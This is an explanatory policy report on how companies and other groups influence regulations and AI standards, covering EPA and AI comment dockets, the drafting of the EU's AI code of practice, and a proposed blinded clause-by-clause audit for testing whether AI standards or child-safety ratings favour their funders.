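In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied individual requirements in EPA rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the others. But within a single rule, the link between comments and revisions could have been due to chance. Some rules may attract more comments and more revisions because they are controversial. Most revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on.

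### Before the draft and after the deadline

Companies' largest advantage in the air pollution rules came before the public could comment. Before publishing each proposal, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters. It had nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Another 86 written exchanges with companies followed formal requests for information. The agency didn't have to log these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

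One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave the EPA before the agency began its own work. If an agency starts from such a draft, outsiders may spend the comment period arguing about its details instead of its basic approach.

An EPA official defended early contact with industry by saying that without its help, the agency would be consulting textbooks and writing "ridiculous" rules. But an agency can ask companies for information without leaving everyone else out of the discussion.

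Lobbying also continues after the comment deadline, when the White House reviews many rules before they become final. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

After public comment, companies can sue and negotiate a settlement. For one EPA rule on wood preservatives, 267 people and groups commented, but only three groups took part in the court case. Two environmental groups that had won changes through their comments stayed out of the case, and the litigation undercut some of their gains.

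### Who supplied evidence on AI

AI companies don't seem to dominate the evidence in public comments, although they have a large information advantage elsewhere. Tran and colleagues searched US federal notices for AI topics and selected 40 dockets (the files for a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments.

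An AI model then extracted the citations from hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked its output against 101 documents they had marked by hand. About four-fifths of the extracted citations were correct, and the model had found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. The researchers sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government sources and websites, using databases, a second AI model and manual checks. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, differences between dockets and repeated comments by the same organisation.

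A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained almost ten. The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the business rate. A dagger marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6† | 1.2† |
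| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8† |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1† | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses submitted more comments than any other group (709), but those comments cited fewer research works in total (748) than comments from civil society (1,302) or universities (1,146).

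Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on outside sources, while others rely on assertion or their own authority. They also suggest that companies may make informal arguments and leave their trade associations to cite legal and government sources. Another likely reason is that much of what an AI company knows isn't published. If OpenAI described the results of an internal test in a comment, it would supply evidence without citing anything. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, so they may put less effort into comments. Tran and colleagues don't test any of these explanations.

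Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. About half of their comments cited it at least once, and no type of commenter clearly differed from the others. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. But the researchers counted a self-citation only if one of the cited work's authors belonged to the commenting organisation. If Google cited a university study that it had paid for, the citation would not count.

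None of this shows whose comments changed policy. Many of the dockets haven't produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the comments. They also didn't examine how commenters used their citations. A company's comment with one persuasive example may have changed an official's mind when a university comment with ten references had no effect. Evidence may help, since respondents to a survey of 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

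Research on tobacco rules points to a different problem, the quality of the evidence cited in comments. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) found that opponents of rules proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration relied more than supporters on sources that hadn't been peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest, according to Tran and colleagues' summary. In the AI comments, about 42% of the cited research articles were preprints, which hadn't yet been peer reviewed, and the share didn't clearly differ by type of commenter.

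The two findings are compatible. Hemmerich and colleagues grouped commenters by whether they supported the rule, while Tran and colleagues grouped them by the kind of organisation they represented. The second method would put a company that wants stricter AI rules in the same group as one that wants none. Preprints are also routine in AI research, so citing one is weak evidence of a commenter's motives. To repeat the tobacco comparison for AI, researchers would have to record each commenter's position and find out who funded the studies the commenter cited.

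### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of early comment, because participants could respond to several drafts. The voluntary code helps developers of models such as ChatGPT and Gemini comply with the AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could give feedback through plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025), and experts chaired four working groups. Companies therefore didn't choose the authors or write the text, and participants didn't have to win a committee seat, as they would to take part in the EU's joint AI standards committee.

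Access still wasn't equal, because companies that develop the models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups, as well as the general meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, alleges that large technology companies used their advantages to weaken the code. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The European Writers' Council, which had taken part in the process, also objected to it in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

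The third draft, published in March 2025, moved in the direction the companies wanted by making the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed on.

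In June, as the drafting was ending, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. If the accusation is correct, the timing made the problem worse, because nobody else would have had another draft to comment on.

The campaigners also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that, according to the campaigners, the Commission hadn't responded when they raised the issue in April. The Commission had said at the outset that it would hold the separate workshops for model developers because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a fair reason to ask developers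 which tests would work, but a weaker reason to give them a separate opportunity to argue about which risks the code should cover.

The final code, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board approved in August 2025, partly reversed the change to the third draft. Developers of the most capable models must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they look for serious risks. But the code requires them to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

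The companies had clear access and the third draft suited them, but this doesn't prove that their lobbying caused the change. The experts may have decided for themselves that discrimination, for example, was too hard to measure in a general-purpose model. Public objections may have led to the partial reversal, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The published drafts show what changed, but not which comment or meeting led to each change.

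### What makes comment useful

Drafters should invite comments before they write the first draft, when outsiders can still influence what the standard will cover. For a chatbot standard, they could publish a two-page list of the harms they intend to test for and ask what is missing. It would be much easier for a children's charity to point out then that the list omits emotional dependence than to persuade a committee later to add a chapter on it. The log of contacts that a firewall requires would show any talks the drafters had with companies before inviting comments.

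Published replies are useful if they give reasons that an outsider can check. Love's findings suggest that a polite acknowledgement may only protect the drafters. In a good reply, the drafters would explain whether they changed the text and, if they didn't, what evidence would have persuaded them to. They could answer identical comments together so that a letter-writing campaign doesn't take up all their time.

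Public-interest groups also need money to take part. The air pollution rules suggest that treating each comment fairly isn't enough when one side submits most of them. A convener could pay for a few organisations to hire technical staff for the whole project, ideally from a fund that the companies don't control. Those organisations may have more influence if they work together. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions that included different kinds of organisation.

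Finally, readers need a record of what changed. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal that agencies explain how public participation affected each rule. An AI standards body could go further and keep a record for every clause. If the drafters raised the permitted failure rate in a safety test from 5% to 7%, the entry would name whoever asked for the change and give the drafters' reason. Someone would have to write these entries by hand, because Fan and Yao found that software comparing two texts was poor at telling a change of wording from a change of substance. The record should also cover requests that arrive after the comment deadline, and if one changes a requirement, the drafters should reopen that clause for comment.

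## How could anyone tell whether an AI standard favours its funders?

The most direct way to tell is a content audit, which compares each clause of a finished standard with its funders' stated preferences. Looking only at how the drafters worked can give conflicting answers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups objected to companies' access to the drafting of the EU's AI code, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical. Neither view shows whose wording ended up in the code.

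### How a content audit would work

The auditor would ideally start before the drafters do:

1. Record what each party wants the standard to require.
2. List every clause on which the funders and other parties disagreed, including proposals that never reached a draft.
3. For each disputed clause, give two coders the rival proposals and the final wording, without names. Working separately, they decide which proposal the final wording is closer to, or mark it as a compromise.
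4. Ask a separate group to weight the clauses by their importance for safety before anyone counts the wins.
5. Repeat the exercise on a similar standard with different funders, and compare the results.

Companies' public statements are often too general for the first step. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI accepts a responsibility to build products with "appropriate safeguards by default", a description that almost any clause would fit. Comments on a draft are more specific but still incomplete. Tran and colleagues describe them as what AI companies are willing to put on paper, and note that the industry also exerts influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The auditor would therefore need private submissions and meeting notes too.

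A convener can make the first step impossible by promising commenters privacy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains how its working group used the more than 60 submissions it received on the draft, but doesn't attribute individual points to anyone. People may comment more frankly on those terms, but outsiders can't tell who asked for which change.

A company that expects an audit could also make extreme demands it doesn't care about, so that it appears to lose often. Documents written before anyone mentioned an audit would be harder to manipulate in this way.

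Even with names removed, the coders may guess who wrote a proposal, since a phrase like "where commercially reasonable" suggests a company. The auditor can check by asking them to guess who wrote each one. If they are right much more than half the time, they weren't really working blind. The auditor should also report how often the coders agreed, because judgements like these can vary widely, as they did in Birhane and colleagues' study of regulatory capture.

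### Forty disputed clauses

Suppose the coders can name a winner for 40 disputed clauses in a chatbot safety standard, and the funders' wording wins 26 of them. If each side were equally likely to win each clause, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. For 28 wins, it would be about 2%.

Many researchers use 5% as a cut-off, so they would treat 28 wins as evidence that the standard favours its funders and 26 as inconclusive. But 26 wins wouldn't show that the standard is neutral. Even if the funders had a 65% chance of winning each clause, an audit of 40 clauses would fail to reach the cut-off more than half the time.

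Winning 28 decisions would not prove bias by the funders either, because they may have had better arguments. The auditor could check by asking independent engineers to review all 40 decisions, again without names. Suppose the engineers would have accepted the winning wording on technical grounds in 12 of the funders' 28 wins and 2 of the other side's 12. Setting those decisions aside leaves the funders with 16 wins against 10, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about a third of the time. The engineers have to review both sides' wins, because setting aside only the funders' would hide real bias.

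The 2% figure also holds only if the drafters decided each clause separately, but committees often trade one clause for another. If they had settled the 40 clauses in ten packages of four, 28 wins could mean that the funders won seven packages out of ten. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 34% of the time.

A tie can be just as misleading. Suppose each side wins 20 clauses, but one of the funders' 20 lets companies test their own models instead of requiring outside testers. If that clause is weighted 20 and every other clause 1, the funders have won 39 of the 59 points, or 66%. If the testing clause is weighted 5, they have won 55%. No calculation can determine the right weight, so the auditor should publish the results under several weights.

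The comparison with another standard matters because there is no reason to expect a fair process to give each side half the clauses. Suppose a publicly funded chatbot standard adopted companies' wording in 22 of 40 disputed clauses, while the company-funded one adopted it in 28 of 40. The relative risk is 1.27, the same as the Cochrane review found for favourable efficacy results in drug studies. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.80, so a single pair of standards this size couldn't reliably detect an effect that large. With the same percentages, each standard would need more than 80 disputed clauses for the interval to exclude 1.

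### The nearest existing work

A limited search found no blinded, clause-by-clause audit of an AI standard or benchmark from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces technology companies' lobbying positions through the European Commission's proposals to weaken the AI Act and other digital laws. However, it covers draft laws, not standards, and the researchers knew whose positions they were looking for.

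The same groups' earlier investigation of the EU's AI code includes some evidence of the kind an audit needs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google and Microsoft, in confidential papers, used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk, and that the third draft made it one. That draft also reduced a proposed duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other parties' datasets to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

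These examples tie a stated preference to a change in the text, which is much better evidence than a count of meetings. But the campaigners were looking for clauses the companies had won, and an audit would also have to count the ones they lost. The campaigners also take the identical wording as a sign of coordination, though both companies could have copied a trade association's text. In either case, an auditor shouldn't treat the two requests as independent support for the change.

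Companies can also dismiss a campaign group's findings more easily than those of a blinded audit. Apple, TikTok and several trade associations have rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory about lobbying in the EU, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Work on benchmarks has mostly identified motives and individual scandals. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that Scale AI evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. A company that sells both training data and evaluations has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. An auditor could check whether those clients rank higher on the company's own tests than on unrelated tests of the same skills. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) warns that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. A content audit doesn't need to prove intent, because sponsorship bias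 can occur without it.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings

The Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings might reveal sponsorship bias, because they cover its funders' products as well as their competitors'. Its parent, Common Sense Media, issued several of the best-known ratings before the Institute opened on 5 May 2026. The table combines ratings from Common Sense Media (2025) and the Youth AI Safety Institute.

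| Product | Rating | Date | Is the maker a listed funder of the Institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | High risk | 23 October 2025 | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation |
| Grok | Unacceptable risk | 22 January 2026 | No |
| Claude | Moderate risk | 25 March 2026 | Yes, Anthropic |
| Google's AI search | Unacceptable risk | 14 July 2026 | No |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable risk | 7 October 2026 | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation |

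In September 2026, Claude and ChatGPT, both made by companies with ties to the Institute's funding, had better ratings than Grok and Google's AI search. That could suggest favouritism, but assigning the same four ratings at random would give these two companies' products the two better ones one time in six. In October, ChatGPT's rating fell to "unacceptable", which left Claude as the only one of the four with a better rating. A random assignment would give that rating to either Claude or ChatGPT half the time.

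The apparent pattern would also be weaker if the comparison included Common Sense Media's "high risk" rating for versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers, and its "unacceptable" rating for OpenAI's video app Sora.

The products also differ in ways that should affect their ratings. Claude is meant for adults, has no companion features, and has relatively few teenage users, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens is aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the Institute considers how many young people a failure could reach and whether families can avoid a feature. It also says that the Institute's researchers and advisers decide the overall rating by judgement, not by a formula. Two honest teams could therefore rate the same product differently.

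A November 2025 review allows a somewhat closer comparison because it covered a single use. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to young people's mental health conditions. This finding shows no sign of favouritism, but the review predates the Institute.

The October rating is the best evidence that the Institute has kept its editorial promise. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. If the OpenAI Foundation had been able to block a damaging result, it would probably have blocked this one.

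But a harsh rating can also be wrong. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that, according to OpenAI, much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute reported that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. An outsider would need the test logs to tell how much of the problem came from the linking delay.

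Claude's rating history is no more conclusive. Its rating worsened from "minimal risk" in August 2024 (Axios, *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens*, 2024) to "moderate risk" in March 2026. The later assessment also criticised Anthropic for rolling back its main safety commitment. Both assessments came before the Institute opened, although Anthropic may already have been discussing its donation by March. Claude had also gained features such as web search between the two assessments.

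A better test would be to remove the product names from the Institute's recorded conversations and ask an outside team to rate them again. If the team rated the funders' products more harshly than the Institute did but agreed with it on the others, that would be a sign of bias. The team might recognise some chatbots by their style, so the auditor should again ask them to guess which product each conversation came from. This would test how the Institute applies its criteria, but not whether the criteria favour anyone.

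A dispute over homework shows how a content audit could examine the criteria. Parents can set "Study Hours", during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor teenagers instead of giving them answers, but the teenagers can leave this mode. The Institute treats that as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that the option to leave was deliberate and that the company had consulted education experts and teenagers. An auditor could write down a possible clause now: "A teenager must not be able to leave a study mode that a parent has set." If a later standard allowed teenagers to leave, the auditor would record an outcome in OpenAI's favour and ask independent education experts whether the company's reasons were good.

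### Looking for what isn't there

Even a careful audit of disputed clauses can miss a subject that nobody raised. To find omissions, the auditor needs a list of hazards compiled by people who haven't read the standard, perhaps from lawsuits, incident reports and interviews with doctors and teachers.

Suppose the list contains 30 hazards, of which 13 would be expensive for the funders to fix. The standard omits six hazards, including five of the expensive ones. If cost had played no part, five or more of the six omissions would be expensive ones only about 4% of the time. This would be a good reason to question the drafters, but it would not prove bias, because the hazards that cost most to fix may also be the hardest to test.

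The Youth AI Safety Institute tests for five severe harms, which it calls "Red Lines":

- suicide and self-harm
- sexual exploitation
- dangerous substances
- beliefs that reflect impaired reality
- disordered eating

Emotional dependence on a chatbot isn't a Red Line, although one of the Institute's eight broader principles covers it. The Institute reserves Red Lines for failures that can cause extreme and often irreversible damage. That is a reasonable basis for leaving emotional dependence out, though a sceptic might note that companies benefit when users keep coming back. The Institute also says that the list isn't exhaustive and that its ratings concern present harms, not future ones.

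A funder's products can also be missing from the reviews. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* lists reviews of recommendation systems on Instagram and TikTok but none of a product from Pinterest, which is one of the Institute's funders. Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent, reviewed those two systems before the Institute opened and may have considered them more urgent. If it published a rule for choosing products, such as starting with those that most teenagers use, outsiders could check whether it should have reviewed a Pinterest product by now.

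Gaps can also arise because some things are easier to measure. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, who works for the Institute, warns against letting the available methods decide what evaluators measure. Torney's example is tests that connect directly to an AI model, which are easy to run in large numbers but often leave out the parental controls and crisis features in the product that teenagers use. A standard that relied on such tests could miss failures in those features even if no funder had wanted to hide them.

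Thresholds need a separate check, because even a demanding one may require no change from the funders. Suppose three funders' chatbots detect 96%, 97% and 99% of messages from teenagers in crisis, and the standard requires 95%. All three already pass, while a rival that detects 93% has to improve. The threshold could still be sensible, just as a seat-belt rule is useful even after most carmakers have fitted belts. The auditor should find out whether the drafters knew the funders' scores when they chose the threshold, and what clinical evidence they had for it.

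The Institute's 95% threshold passes this check for at least one funder, because ChatGPT fell below it on three of the five Red Lines. But the Institute sets thresholds separately for each test plan and may update them. Publishing each threshold before testing begins would show that the Institute hadn't changed it after seeing a product's score.

Finally, the auditor should check whether anyone outside the funders could run each test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports researchers' concern that current benchmark tasks suit companies with large datasets and a lot of computing power. Repeating a test is valuable because outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report, according to research cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The version tested matters too. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama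 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the one Meta released.

The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens includes both kinds of evidence. The Institute used test accounts, which another group could also set up, and found that ChatGPT failed to give a crisis referral in more than one in four cases where the Institute's testers thought one was needed. OpenAI replied that, according to its own larger-scale data, ChatGPT was showing more hotline information to users under 18. ChatGPT could show more hotline numbers and still miss a quarter of the teenagers who needed one. To find out whether it does, outsiders would need a random sample of real conversations with identifying details removed, which only OpenAI can supply.
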